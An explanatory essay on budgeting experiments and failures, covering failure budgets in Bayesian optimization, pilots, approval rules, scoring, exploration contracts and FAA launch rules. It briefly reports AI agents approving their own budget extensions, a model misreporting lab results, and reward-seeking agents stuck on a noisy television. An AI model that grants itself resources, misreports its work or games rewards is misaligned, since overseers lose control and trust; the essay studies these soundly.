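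A plain cap also lets runs continue when they have no chance of finishing within it. *TokenCast* (2026) forecasts how many more tokens a run will need and stops it when the forecast plus the tokens already used exceeds the budget. In a replay of recorded runs, this method completed as many runs as a plain cap at all seven budgets tested. Because it forecasts only token use, it will not stop a run that needs few more tokens but is certain to be wrong.

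### A budget of failures

A cap on failures makes the most sense when a failure costs much more than an ordinary trial, for example because someone has to repair a machine. The strictest cap is zero, which can have significant drawbacks that are harder to notice.

Suppose a drill runs safely at up to 1,000 revolutions a minute. Between 1,000 and 1,400 it shakes so badly that the bit breaks, but from 1,400 to 2,000 it runs safely again and drills much faster. A method that allows no failures starts from a speed known to be safe and moves only to nearby speeds that its model predicts are safe. The shaking gets worse as it approaches 1,000, so it stops there and never finds the faster range. A method allowed to break a few bits can try 1,700. If a bit costs $50 and faster drilling is worth $10,000, banning failures costs far more than it saves. A ban is easier to defend where a failure would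 be irreversible, such as losing a submarine under ice.

*Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) presents a search method that deliberately uses up a fixed budget of failures. In Bayesian optimization, a program fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses the model to choose the next setting. The user sets how many trials the method may run and how many may fail. After every trial, the method raises or lowers the probability of success it requires.

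It does the adjusting on a scale z, the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the required probability under a normal curve:

change in z = (z_safe − z) × F / B + (z_risk − z) × B / (2T)

F is 1 if the last trial failed and 0 otherwise, B is the number of failures still allowed, and T is the number of trials left. z_safe corresponds to a required probability of 99%, and z_risk to 1%. The first term shifts the method toward safer trials after a failure, especially when few failures remain. The second slowly shifts it toward riskier trials, especially when many failures but few trials remain.

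With a budget of ten failures over 100 trials, the method starts at a required probability of 10%. This falls to about 9% if the first trial succeeds and rises to about 18% if it fails. But if a failure leaves only one more in the budget with 50 trials to go, the required probability jumps from 10% to about 99%. Once the budget is used up, it stays at 99% for the remaining trials.

While the required probability is below 50%, the method can choose any setting. It multiplies how promising each setting looks by its chance of success, so it avoids regions that have already proved bad. Above 50%, it considers only settings that meet the requirement. In practice it takes risks early, when many trials remain to exploit a better region, and spends the later trials improving the best region it has found.

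Marco and colleagues compared the new method with two others that model the chance of failure but don't track a budget, and stopped those two once they reached the failure limit. On a standard test problem with six adjustable settings and a limit of ten failures and 100 trials, the new method completed an average of 90 safe trials, compared with 68 and 61 for the others. Its final regret averaged 0.09, compared with 0.33 and 0.14, but results varied so much between runs that its advantage over the better of the other two is uncertain. On a problem with ten settings, all three methods ended far from the best answer. The new method also did best at shrinking a neural network, with five failures allowed in 20 trials, and at balancing a simulated pole on a cart, with 15 allowed in 100, but these tests were repeated only five and ten times, respectively.

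None of these tests included a zero-failure method, so the claim that such methods miss better regions rests on the reasoning in the drill example. That reasoning is sound wherever safe regions are separated, but it doesn't show how often they are.

A fixed budget of ten failures treats the first ten as free and the eleventh as infinitely expensive, even though a broken drill bit costs $50 each time. If someone can put a price on a failure, subtracting that price from the value of each trial is better than counting failures. Counting is useful when the price is hard to state but it is clear how many failures are acceptable, as when a laboratory has ten spare parts and cannot get more this year.

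A budget that is too small can also end a search before it has found anything. Ascia, Raponi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feasibility-Driven Trust Region Bayesian Optimization* that a search may use much of its budget just to find one acceptable setting. If one setting in ten is acceptable, a random search has a 35% chance of failing on all of its first ten tries.

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* places failure budgets between two older approaches. "Safe" methods avoid violations in every trial, while "constrained" methods require only the final answer to be acceptable. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) lets the user limit the rate of violations instead of the number. Its method kept violations below the chosen rate and reached better results when the user allowed a higher rate.

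Letting a system take more risk does not always improve its results. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) gave a learning system a "safety budget" that sets how much risk it may take, and tested it on simulated trains. In one version of the task, a budget of 0.1 led to an average of 124 crashes during training and a final score of 10.2, while a budget of 0.001 led to almost no crashes and a score of 9.4. In two other versions, the system never crashed at any budget, and its score hardly changed.

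Other methods focus on learning more from each failure. When a machine crashes, the crash itself is often all there is to record. According to *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026), a search can still use that information, either by training a second model to predict where crashes happen or by adding artificial bad results that steer the search away from them. *SLO-Guard* (2026) applies the same idea to the settings of servers that run language models.

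Zero-failure methods have improved too. The robot in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025) always keeps a safe backup route ready. It considers routes that would help it learn about its surroundings, rejects any that are unsafe or would exceed the mission's budget, and becomes less cautious as it learns. This reduces the drawbacks of banning failures, provided that the robot can learn what it needs while staying safe.

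### A cheap pilot before a costly run

A project can spend part of its budget on a pilot, a small trial that helps decide whether to pay for a large one.

Suppose a full experiment costs 40, success is worth 100, and a research direction has a 30% chance of success. Running the experiment would lose 10 on average, so the laboratory should not do it. Suppose also that a pilot costs 2, and gives a good result for 90% of directions that would succeed and 20% of those that would not. The pilot will give a good result 41% of the time. The chance of success is then 66%, so the full experiment gains about 26 on average. Running the pilot first, and the full experiment only after a good result, gains 8.6 on average after subtracting the pilot's cost, which makes the project worthwhile.

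For a direction with a 90% chance of success, the same pilot wastes money, because the full experiment would be worth running even if the pilot went badly.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research*, built this choice into a research agent. The agent keeps a library of its earlier experiments in the same project. Each entry contains a record of what happened and a short lesson, which gives the finding, the conditions under which it holds and what it implies for future use of resources. When the agent considers a new direction, it looks up relevant entries and judges whether they are enough to decide. If so, it pursues, revises or rejects the direction without further tests. Otherwise, it identifies the missing piece of evidence and designs a pilot of at most 120 seconds to get it.

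On 25 machine-learning topics, the agent scored 0.674 out of 1, against 0.596 for the best of three other systems. It also used 11.4% fewer tokens than that system. Its score fell to 0.565 without pilots and to 0.506 without the library of past experiments.

The drop without pilots is good evidence that pilots help this agent, but the result has limits. A language model gave the scores. Four runs on a single topic ranged from about 0.68 to 0.77, a spread as wide as the gap between the two systems, though an average over 25 topics should be steadier. Most importantly, Wei and colleagues counted the language model's tokens but not the experiments' processor time, which a pilot is supposed to save. A two-minute pilot also cannot detect an effect that takes hours of training to appear.

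A long run can serve as its own pilot if someone checks it early. Sun and colleagues describe an agent that starts a five-hour job, sets an alarm for five hours and then finds that the program crashed after five seconds. Most such bugs show up almost immediately, so a check after five minutes would save nearly all of the lost time.

### When more money does not help

*TwinLab-Bench* tests whether agents fail mainly because their budgets are too small, using 52 tasks built from the records of real laboratories. The agent receives a laboratory's notes and data up to some date and requests experiments in plain language. A second AI system, which holds the full records, returns realistic readings. In 40 of the tasks, experiments use up a budget, measured in units such as laboratory days or wells on a plate. The budget is usually one to three times what an expert's solution needs. After its experiments,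 the agent submits a report, which scores zero if it misses any essential point.

The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged only 45 out of 100 on these tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 40. Opus 5.5 failed 16 of the tasks that required new experiments. In seven it accepted an explanation without testing it against an alternative, in four it chose a procedure on weak early evidence, and in one it used up a scarce material before the test that should have decided how to use it. In the other four, it misread or misreported its results. In one task, a test for sugar in oysters gave readings about 30% too low. Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out as the cause, but it never tested the transfer of one microlitre of sample, which delivered only about 70% of the intended amount.

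Opus 5.5 failed 21 runs across the 40 tasks that charge for experiments. Only eight of those runs had spent at least 90% of their budget. The researchers repeated these eight with twice the budget, and two passed. Of the six that failed again, three used less than 70% of the doubled budget. Luck may explain one or both of the passes, because the researchers did not also repeat the eight runs with the original budget. They did not repeat the other 13 failed runs, which had money left when they stopped.

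Successful runs were more likely than failed ones to use their full budget. Opus 5.5 spent at least 99% of the budget in 63% of its passing runs and 24% of its failing ones. A spending cap would do little about failures like these, because the agent stopped on its own after accepting a wrong answer.

A stalled project may need a different approach more than it needs more money. The search system in *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) counts the steps since its last real improvement. When the count reaches a limit, the system keeps going but pays for guidance on new tactics, as long as enough money remains to test the advice. The limit rises as the budget runs down, so a stall must last longer late in a run before the system pays for guidance.

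### Letting agents decide

An organization could also let the agent judge whether its work deserves a larger budget. Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* reports a 2026 test of this. GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, repaired software with a budget of 50,000 tokens per task. Ramp first showed agents a running count of their spending. None of the more than 14,000 messages from several families of models mentioned the budget. Ramp then added a tool for requesting a larger budget, and no agent used it in more than 5,000 turns.

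Next, Ramp made the agent decide whether to continue when its tokens ran out. The agent approved its own extension 97% of the time when the instructions presented continuing as the default, and 79% of the time when they presented continuing and stopping neutrally. This gap is more worrying than the rates themselves, because the wording of the instructions should not change whether a repair is worth finishing. The rates alone do not show that the agent approved too often, since that depends on how many of the runs would have succeeded.

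Ramp concludes that a separate system should control spending. That conclusion suits its business, since Ramp sells spending controls, and academic work only partly supports it. Nabi and colleagues also found that telling an agent its budget does not help. But *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's own judgment can be useful if someone asks for it separately and acts on the answer.

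Lin and colleagues recorded five models working on puzzles, searches, software repairs and the management of a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run and, at every step, prompted the same model to estimate how much more it would need to spend, or to judge whether the task had become impossible. The models' assessments were too optimistic. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, stopping each run the first time its model rated the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This is a crude belief rule that uses the model's own judgment instead of a calculated threshold.

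Ramp's alternative was a second model, the controller, which saw the task, the files changed, the tests run and the tokens used, and approved or denied more money. Ramp tried six models as controllers on 100 stopped runs, half of which would have succeeded with more tokens. Two decided correctly 65% and 67% of the time. The other four scored between 49% and 56%, no better than chance. By Ramp's own figures, these four turned down 40% to 52% of the runs that would have failed anyway, so they had trouble telling good runs from bad ones, although Ramp describes them as approving in almost every case.

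When Ramp gave the controllers the true chance of success for each run, all six made every decision correctly. As in the study by Gogleva and colleagues, the controllers could use probabilities but could not estimate them well. When a "colleague" recommended the wrong decision, accuracy fell to between 6% and 34% for five of the six. Moving the decision to a separate model is therefore not enough if that model has little evidence or follows wrong advice.

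The scoring rule gave controllers 1 point for approving an extension if the run went on to succeed, 0 if it failed, and always 1/2 for denying. A controller should therefore approve when the chance of success is above 50%. This rule gives no credit for what a failed run teaches. If that lesson were worth 0.2 points, the expected score for approving would be p + 0.2 × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success, and the controller should approve whenever p is above 37.5%. A value of 0.2 is probably too high for a routine software repair, but zero is often too low for a research project whose failures can save money on later trials.

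## Approval rules and the difficulty of checking what was learned

The controllers in Ramp's test earned nothing for approving a run that failed, so they did best by approving only runs that were more likely than not to succeed. An organization that approves research trials in this way can easily pick the wrong ones. Suppose it is considering three trials that cost 5 each (the numbers are invented):

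| | Routine repeat | Long shot | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 95% | 10% | 80% |
| What the result could change | Nothing | A success opens up a gain of 150 | A failure averts a loss of 60 |
| Value of the trial | 0 | 15 | 12 |
| Net value | −5 | +10 | +7 |

A rule that approves anything with at least a 50% chance of success accepts the repeat and the final check, for a net value of 2. Running the long shot and the final check would be worth 17. Approving everything would be worth 12, so even having no rule would be better than using this one. Moving the threshold does not help much, because any threshold low enough to admit the long shot also admits the repeat. The agents in Kanke's study similarly ranked likely successes first.

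The obvious replacement is to approve a trial if its expected value is greater than its cost. That rule gets all three right, but it needs probabilities and payoffs that often only the proposer knows.

### What the approver has to take on trust

The long shot is worth running if its chance of success is above 5/150, or 3.3%. A proposer who thinks the chance is 1% can write down 4% and get approval for a trial that loses 3.5 on average. The approver will be slow to notice, because 50 such trials would all fail 13% of the time if the true chance were 4%, and 61% of the time if it were 1%.

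Drug regulators face the same problem, and they partly avoid it by making the company pay for the trial. The company may know how good its drug is, while the regulator sees only the data. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) further develops *principal-agent hypothesis testing*, a framework for such cases. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the trial costs $60 million. A company that knows its drug is useless will run the trial only if approval is worth more than $1.2 billion. The regulator doesn't need to know the company's private odds, because the company uses them to decide whether to run the trial. This works less well inside an organization, where the proposer usually spends someone else's money.

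The approver also needs to know which decision the trial could change. A failure's value comes from the plan it overturns, so a proposer can make a trial look more valuable by claiming to have had a worse plan. The final check is worth 12 if the team would otherwise launch a faulty product. If the team has already decided to cancel the launch, the check is worth nothing, but the proposal may look the same. In other cases the decision belongs to another team or is years away, and nobody can say what it is. An approver who counts unstated decisions as zero will reject most basic research, but accepting "this could help somebody" as a justification would mean approving every proposal.

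The hardest thing to check is what a team learned. An approver can see the invoice, the result and the report, but not how the result changed anyone's beliefs. The result alone doesn't even show whether the team tried. Suppose the approver is 80% sure that a team is properly running experiments that are unlikely to succeed. A team that does so will fail 90% of the time, and a team that does nothing will always fail. One failure lowers the approver's confidence only to 78%, and ten lower it to 58%.

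Because it is hard to check what a failed experiment taught, it is risky to excuse informative failures. If they do not count against a failure budget, a team that has used up its budget gains by calling its next failure informative. That claim will rarely be an outright lie, so it is hard to reject. But if every failure counts equally, teams will avoid experiments that are unlikely to succeed.

Rewarding an automated system for each surprising result could avoid arguments about labels, but it leads to the *noisy-television problem*. For example, an agent in a maze might earn a reward whenever it sees something it did not predict. At first this sends it into unexplored rooms. If it then finds a television showing random static, it earns the most reward by staying to watch, because it can never predict the next picture.

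A broken sensor is the laboratory equivalent of the television. If it returns one of eight readings at random, each reading carries 3 bits of surprise, no matter how many the agent has already taken. A perfect test of an evenly balanced yes-or-no question carries 1 bit, and repeating it carries none. Rewarding the expected reduction in uncertainty about a stated question solves this problem in principle, because random readings are equally likely under every hypothesis. But the agent still has to recognize that the readings are random, and if it has a poor model of the sensor, it may keep looking for a pattern.

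### Written plans and scored forecasts

A simple precaution is to have the proposer write down before the trial what the team will do after each possible result. For the routine repeat, the entries for success and failure are the same, so the approver can reject the trial without estimating probabilities. This record also preserves the original plan, which anyone estimating the value of a failure later will need.

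Afterwards, the approver can check whether the team did what it wrote, because actions are much easier to observe than beliefs. A single final check that changes nothing isn't suspicious, since the product passes 80% of the time. But if a team has run fifty such checks, about ten should have failed and led to a canceled launch. If none did, either the forecasts were wrong or the team ignored the results.

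Proposers can still invent a decision to put on the form. A good trial may also produce a result that nobody thought to list, so an approver who penalizes every departure from the form will discourage teams from acting on such results.

Forecasts need a separate check, such as the Brier score, the squared error that Kanke used to grade agents. If the proposer really believes the chance of success is p but states r, the score they should expect is

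p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first part does not depend on what they state, and the second is zero only if they are honest. A scoring method with this property is called *proper*. Someone who believes the long shot has a 10% chance expects a score of 0.09 if they state 10%. If they state 60%, they expect 0.1 × 0.4² + 0.9 × 0.6², or 0.34.

This gives proposers a reason to be honest only if they care more about the score than about approval. It also barely discourages small exaggerations of small probabilities. Stating 4% instead of 1% worsens the expected score by only 0.0009, but the higher figure is enough to win approval for a long shot with negative expected value.

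Comparing raw scores between teams also favors those that choose trials with predictable results. An honest forecaster expects a score of about 0.05 on the routine repeat, 0.09 on the long shot and 0.16 on the final check, so the routine repeat earns the best score even though it is worthless. A laboratory that rewards low scores will get proposals for more trials like it. It should instead compare forecasters on the same trials.

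Nobody runs rejected trials, so they never get a score, and an approver who wrongly dismisses good long shots will never find out. Running a few randomly chosen rejected proposals would provide some evidence, though some of those trials would probably be poor.

### AI reviewers

A laboratory can also ask someone with nothing to gain from the trial for an opinion. If agents are proposing thousands of trials, the reviewer will probably have to be an AI model too. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well twelve models, all now superseded, could do this job.

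They started with papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and kept 1,099 whose human reviewers broadly agreed about the soundness of the methods. They then used a model to extract each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments, leaving out the results. They labeled 641 of these proposals sound and 458 weak, based on the human reviewers' scores. The models had to tell the sound proposals from the weak ones.

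| Average over the twelve models | Ordinary instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals approved | 91.8% | 36.2% |
| Weak proposals approved | 74.0% | 19.9% |

The strict instructions were to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong. GPT-5.4, the most accurate model under ordinary instructions, rejected every proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, approving 66% of the sound proposals and 28% of the weak ones.

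Approval from a typical model is weak evidence that a proposal is sound. If half of all proposals are sound, one approved under the ordinary instructions has a 55% chance of being sound, and one approved under the strict instructions has a 65% chance. Rejection under the ordinary instructions is more informative, lowering the chance to 24%.

Which instructions are better depends on the cost of mistakes. Suppose half of the proposals are sound and running a sound one gains 10. The average gain per proposal is then:

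| | Run everything | Ordinary reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a weak proposal loses 5 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| If a weak proposal loses 15 | −2.5 | −1.0 | 0.3 |

A strict reviewer with these error rates is worse than no reviewer unless a bad trial does a lot of damage.

The human reviewers had seen the finished papers, including the results, so they may have marked down some plans that looked reasonable beforehand. To check this, Ho and colleagues had twelve machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. Under ordinary instructions, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged weak. A reviewing system that looks up related papers approved nearly everything at its usual thresholds, and it still approved 65.7% of the weak proposals at a higher threshold.

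The models do detect glaring faults. When the researchers replaced the experiments in 100 sound proposals with ones that plainly did not match the hypotheses, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The weak proposals that the models approved presumably had subtler flaws. The study covers only machine learning, and it does not establish how well human experts would do at the same task.

Even a perfect judge of soundness would not solve the whole approval problem, because the routine repeat may be an excellent experiment and still waste 5.

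### Judging many trials together

An approver can judge whether a proposer exaggerated the chance of success by looking at the team's total results, without deciding which failures were informative. Fifty long shots cost 250, and two successes bring in 300. If each long shot has a 10% chance of success, the team has a 97% chance of covering its costs, compared with only 9% if the proposer exaggerated and the true chance is 1%.

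The comparison works best with many similar trials that do not all depend on the same equipment or assumption. If one bug ruins all fifty trials, the total reflects only the bug. A good total can also hide waste. For example, twenty long shots gain 200 on average, which would offset the cost of forty routine repeats. If the team's failures mainly save money for other teams, its own total will not include that saving.

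### Paying for exploration

When an employer cannot see a worker's effort, economists usually recommend paying for success. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) showed that this can be the wrong approach when the employer wants the worker to explore.

His model has two periods. In each, the worker can idle, use a known method or try a new one, and the employer sees only success or failure. Suppose an idle worker succeeds 20% of the time and one using the known method succeeds 80% of the time. There is a 70% chance that the new method always works and a 30% chance that it never does. Effort costs the worker 1 with the known method and 1.5 with the new one.

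Exploring means trying the new method first and going back to the known one after a failure. It produces 1.64 successes on average, compared with 1.6 from using the known method twice. If successes are valuable enough, the employer will want the worker to explore. Manso's formulas then give two very different contracts:

| Results in the two periods | Total pay, to encourage the known method | Total pay, to encourage exploring |
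|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| Success, then failure | 1.7 | 0 |
| Failure, then success | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Failure, then failure | 0 | 2.8 |

The ordinary contract pays 1.7 for each success, just enough to make working as attractive as idling. Under it, a worker would lose about 0.1 by exploring and gain about 0.7 by using the known method, after accounting for effort.

The exploration contract pays nothing for an early success by itself, because the known method is more likely to produce one. It pays 2.8 for an early failure because that is evidence of exploring. The new method fails 30% of the time and the known method 20%, so a failure is 1.5 times as likely when the worker is exploring. Two successes in a row are weaker evidence, because they are only 1.1 times as likely with exploring (70%) as with the known method (64%).

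Paying only for failure, however, would reward idling, since an idle worker fails 80% of the time. The large payment for two successes prevents this because a worker who idles risks losing it. After an early failure, the extra 1.7 for a later success keeps the worker trying. This is why someone who fails twice earns more than someone who succeeds once and then fails.

A contract can encourage exploration without paying for failure. When two successes are the better evidence of exploration, the contract pays nothing for an early failure and rewards only later success.

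The employer also has to commit to the whole contract in advance. With the numbers above, no sequence of one-period contracts would persuade the worker to try the new method. The threat of dismissal after a failure discourages idling, but it also discourages exploring. A rule that closes a project after its first failure works the same way.

*Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) added differences in ability. An agent works on a project that may be impossible, and the employer can't see the agent's effort or ability. If only one of these were hidden, the employer could still get the agent to stop at the right time. When both are hidden, the most profitable contracts typically make less able agents give up too early.

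One such contract offers a bonus for success that grows over time, because each failure makes the agent more pessimistic. Take the earlier project with a 50% chance of being feasible, a 20% chance of success per trial if it is, and a cost of 5 per trial. If the agent bears that cost, the first trial is worthwhile only if the bonus is at least 50. After four failures, the bonus has to be at least 86.

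Another version pays the agent in advance and then charges penalties that rise the longer the agent goes without success, much as a publisher may reclaim an author's advance. In the model, the employer knows that an agent who accepted this contract has been working, but still charges the penalty because waiving it would remove the reason to work. An approver who cannot observe effort may therefore have to penalize a failure that everyone believes was honest.

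Approval rules can also provide an incentive to experiment. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, studied a regulator that cannot pay a drug company but can decide how much evidence to require for approval. The company bears most of the cost of the trials and can quit at any time. When poor results are about to make the company quit, the regulator does best by lowering the standard just enough to keep it going. The standard never goes back up, and if the evidence becomes bad enough, the regulator lets the company quit. As a result, products with longer trials are more likely to be approved by mistake.

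When the company knows more than the regulator about its drug, the regulator can offer a fast track. A company that reports high confidence gets a low standard at first, but the standard rises if its results fall below a set level. A company with a doubtful drug is more likely to fall below that level, so it has less reason to exaggerate. This addresses the problem of the proposer's prior without anyone having to verify that prior. The model assumes that the regulator sees every result, which in practice requires companies to register their trials in advance.

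Subsidies can also keep a developer experimenting. In *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) simulated a company developing an antibiotic that cures 65% of patients, against a benchmark of 50%. The company can run up to four trials of at most 200 patients each, and the regulator combines the evidence after each one. With the chosen statistical test, the regulator approves the drug once the number of cures exceeds 62% of the number of patients by about three, which means 128 cures in a first trial of 200 patients. The chance of approving a drug below the benchmark stays under 5%, however many trials the company runs.

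A 200-patient trial costs about $62 million, and approval is worth $240 million to the company and $2 billion to society. The best policy was to refund 10.8% of the company's trial costs, but only if the drug won approval. The refund raised the benefit to society by about 5.5% and cut the company's chance of giving up by about 22%.

Running the trials in stages mattered much more, raising the benefit to society by more than 35% compared with a single trial of up to 800 patients with its own best subsidy. These results depend on the assumed costs and sales. The model also assigns no value to what others might learn from a failed drug, so it cannot show whether subsidizing informative failures would be worthwhile.

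### Tests with lemonade and laboratories

Ederer and Manso tested the theory in experiments with 379 people in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013). Each person ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, price and recipe. A letter from the previous manager described a decent strategy for the business district. The school was the best location, but it needed a completely different recipe and price, so first attempts there were likely to earn less.

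| How subjects earned money | Share at the school in the last round |
|---|---|
| Half of the profits from the last ten rounds | 80% |
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 40% |
| Half of the profits from the last ten rounds, but the game ends halfway if early profits are low | 45% |
| The same, with compensation if the game ends halfway | 65% |

Subjects who shared in all profits mostly adjusted the old manager's recipe. Subjects on a fixed wage explored less than those paid for later profits, and they were less careful about it. Only 55% of the fixed-wage group kept good notes, compared with 82% of the group paid for later profits. The threat of early termination removed most of the benefit of tolerating early failure, and a payment worth $2.50 restored about half of it.

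The evidence that later rewards beat both a fixed wage and ordinary profit sharing is strong, but the difference between the fixed wage and profit sharing could be chance (p = 0.09). Ederer and Manso also designed the game so that exploring would be profitable, and subjects could earn enough to keep the game from ending early without exploring. In a business where the known strategy is the best one, the same contract would reward ten rounds of exploration that can't find anything better.

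Evidence from real research supports this. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares two American funders of biology. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds people instead of projects. It appoints researchers for five years and usually renews them at least once, and the first review is lenient. Those it drops get two more years of money. For renewal, researchers submit only their five most notable papers, out of an average of 29 published in the first five years, so their failures hardly count. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically funds specific projects for three to five years and is much less forgiving at renewal.

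The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, according to MIT News, and compared them mainly with 393 scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that HHMI support raised the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than their own least-cited earlier work. Taking more risks would likely increase both hits and flops, a pattern that is harder to explain by HHMI picking people whose careers were already improving.

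But HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, and its support also brings money, prestige and contact with other strong researchers. The study could only partly separate these influences. It also tested the whole package of long terms, freedom and good feedback, so it cannot show how much tolerance of failure contributed.

### Judging decisions by their results

Azoulay and colleagues open with the story of Mario Capecchi, who applied to the NIH in 1980 with three projects. The reviewers liked two but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH funded him and advised him to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it, and it worked. Four years later the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the resulting technique.

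The first reviewers may have judged the odds correctly, even though the story makes them look foolish. Some unlikely projects succeed, and studies rarely open with scientists who ignored similar advice and failed.

*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by its result. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions that differed only in who made them and how they turned out. The students gave better ratings to decisions that turned out well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people. Everyone read about a man with a heart condition who could have an operation. It would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8% of patients. Some read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed, and all then rated the decision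 to operate.

Ratings were 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success than after a failure, depending on whether the patient or the doctor had decided. If ratings follow a normal curve, there is a 71% to 78% chance that a randomly chosen person who read about a success would rate the decision higher than one who read about a failure. The effect was larger than in the original experiment, probably in part because the students had seen both outcomes and could remember their earlier ratings. People who said outcomes should not count also gave higher ratings after a success, by 0.64, though the interval ran from 0.21 to 1.08.

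The raters had no good reason to use the outcome, because they knew the odds. An approver who doesn't know whether a proposer's odds were honest can reasonably treat a failure as evidence that they weren't, but the example of the idle team shows that one failed long shot should change the approver's judgment very little. A laboratory can reduce the bias by having someone review the decision without seeing the result, using only the forecast, plan and records available at the time.

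### Applying this to AI agents

These questions already matter inside AI companies. AI agents did significant engineering work there in early 2026, according to the *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The report summarizes METR's pilot risk assessment, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

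The percentages from the lemonade stand do not apply to an AI agent, which does not draw a wage or worry about its career, but the reasoning about evidence still does. Developers shape agents with rewards during training, and an agent that earns a reward for every early success has the same reason as Manso's worker to stay with a known method. Developers can reward later success instead only if the training task is long enough to include it. The small models in the study by Schmied and colleagues explored more when they earned a bonus for trying new buttons, though a bonus for novelty alone can leave an agent stuck watching the television.

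Hidden effort should be a smaller problem with AI agents than with people. A laboratory can record every command an agent runs and start a fresh copy from the same point to see whether it reaches the same conclusion. But someone still has to examine the records, and thousands of trials produce many of them.

Poor judgment may be a larger problem, as Ramp Labs found with its coding agents. Even a contract that gives an honest expert a reason to reveal what they know cannot get a good estimate from an agent that does not have one.

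The people who run the agents do have wages and careers, so the economic models apply to them directly. A manager whose bonus depends on the success rate has a strong incentive to fill the agents' schedule with routine repeat experiments, even if the agents are good at exploring.

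## Existing rules that treat test failures differently

Regulators, accountants and owners of expensive robots also have to decide which failures to excuse. They rely on facts an outsider can check, such as whether the operator announced the risk beforehand or where the debris landed, and rarely try to measure what anyone learned.

### Rockets: damage declared in advance

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial space launches in the United States, classifies a failure as a *mishap* if it has any of nine results. *Organization and Definitions*, in the eCFR (the government's online copy of federal regulations), lists them. Some concern the public, such as a serious injury or hazardous debris outside the designated area. Others concern mainly the company, such as the unplanned permanent loss of its vehicle, so a rocket that breaks up harmlessly over an empty sea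 can be a mishap.

Under section 450.173 of the launch rules in the eCFR, the company must notify the FAA within 24 hours of a mishap, or immediately if someone dies or suffers a serious injury, and send a written report within five days. It must then find the root causes and take steps to prevent a recurrence before it flies again, unless the FAA agrees otherwise. This extra work and delay raise *d*, the extra cost of a failure in the earlier formula for a trial's net value.

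Section 450.175 makes an exception for *test-induced damage*. Before the flight, the company tells the FAA the test's objectives, limits, expected outcomes and risks, including what it does not know about how the vehicle will perform. Damage is then not a mishap if it falls within the scope of what they discussed and the test seriously injures nobody, harms no outside property and sends no hazardous debris beyond the hazard area. Since March 2026, the FAA has handled all launch licensing under Part 450, which contains this exception (FAA, 2026).

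SpaceX lost both the booster and the upper stage on Starship's ninth flight, in May 2025, and the FAA treated the two losses differently. According to *FAA requires SpaceX to investigate Starship Flight 9 mishap*, the FAA found that an exception SpaceX had requested covered the loss of the booster. It required an investigation only into the loss of the upper stage, which had not completed its launch or reentry as planned.

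No exception covered the booster on Starship's Flight 12. On May 22, 2026, it failed to relight all the engines it needed for its return and hit the Gulf of Mexico hard. Nobody reported an injury or damage to public property, but the FAA ruled the booster's performance a mishap and told SpaceX to investigate before flying again, according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight* (2026) reported that the FAA closed its review on July 13, which was 52 days after the flight. The rule may not have caused all of that delay, since SpaceX would presumably have wanted to fix the booster anyway.

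Judging each stage separately makes sense for tests like these, because a single verdict on the whole flight can hide one stage's success or another's failure. PBS News' *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms* (2026) reports that on Flight 15, in November 2026, the booster exploded shortly after liftoff, but the launch pad's arms caught the upper stage on its return from space for the first time.

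The information that a company files for an exception resembles the written plans described in the previous section, but the FAA uses it to judge public safety, not whether the test is worth running. Section 450.175 also does not require the company to report what it learned from the damage. Companies must find root causes only for mishaps. This makes some sense, because an undeclared failure is more likely to have surprised the company and to need explaining. But a company could also declare damage from a test that it has run before and can learn nothing more from.

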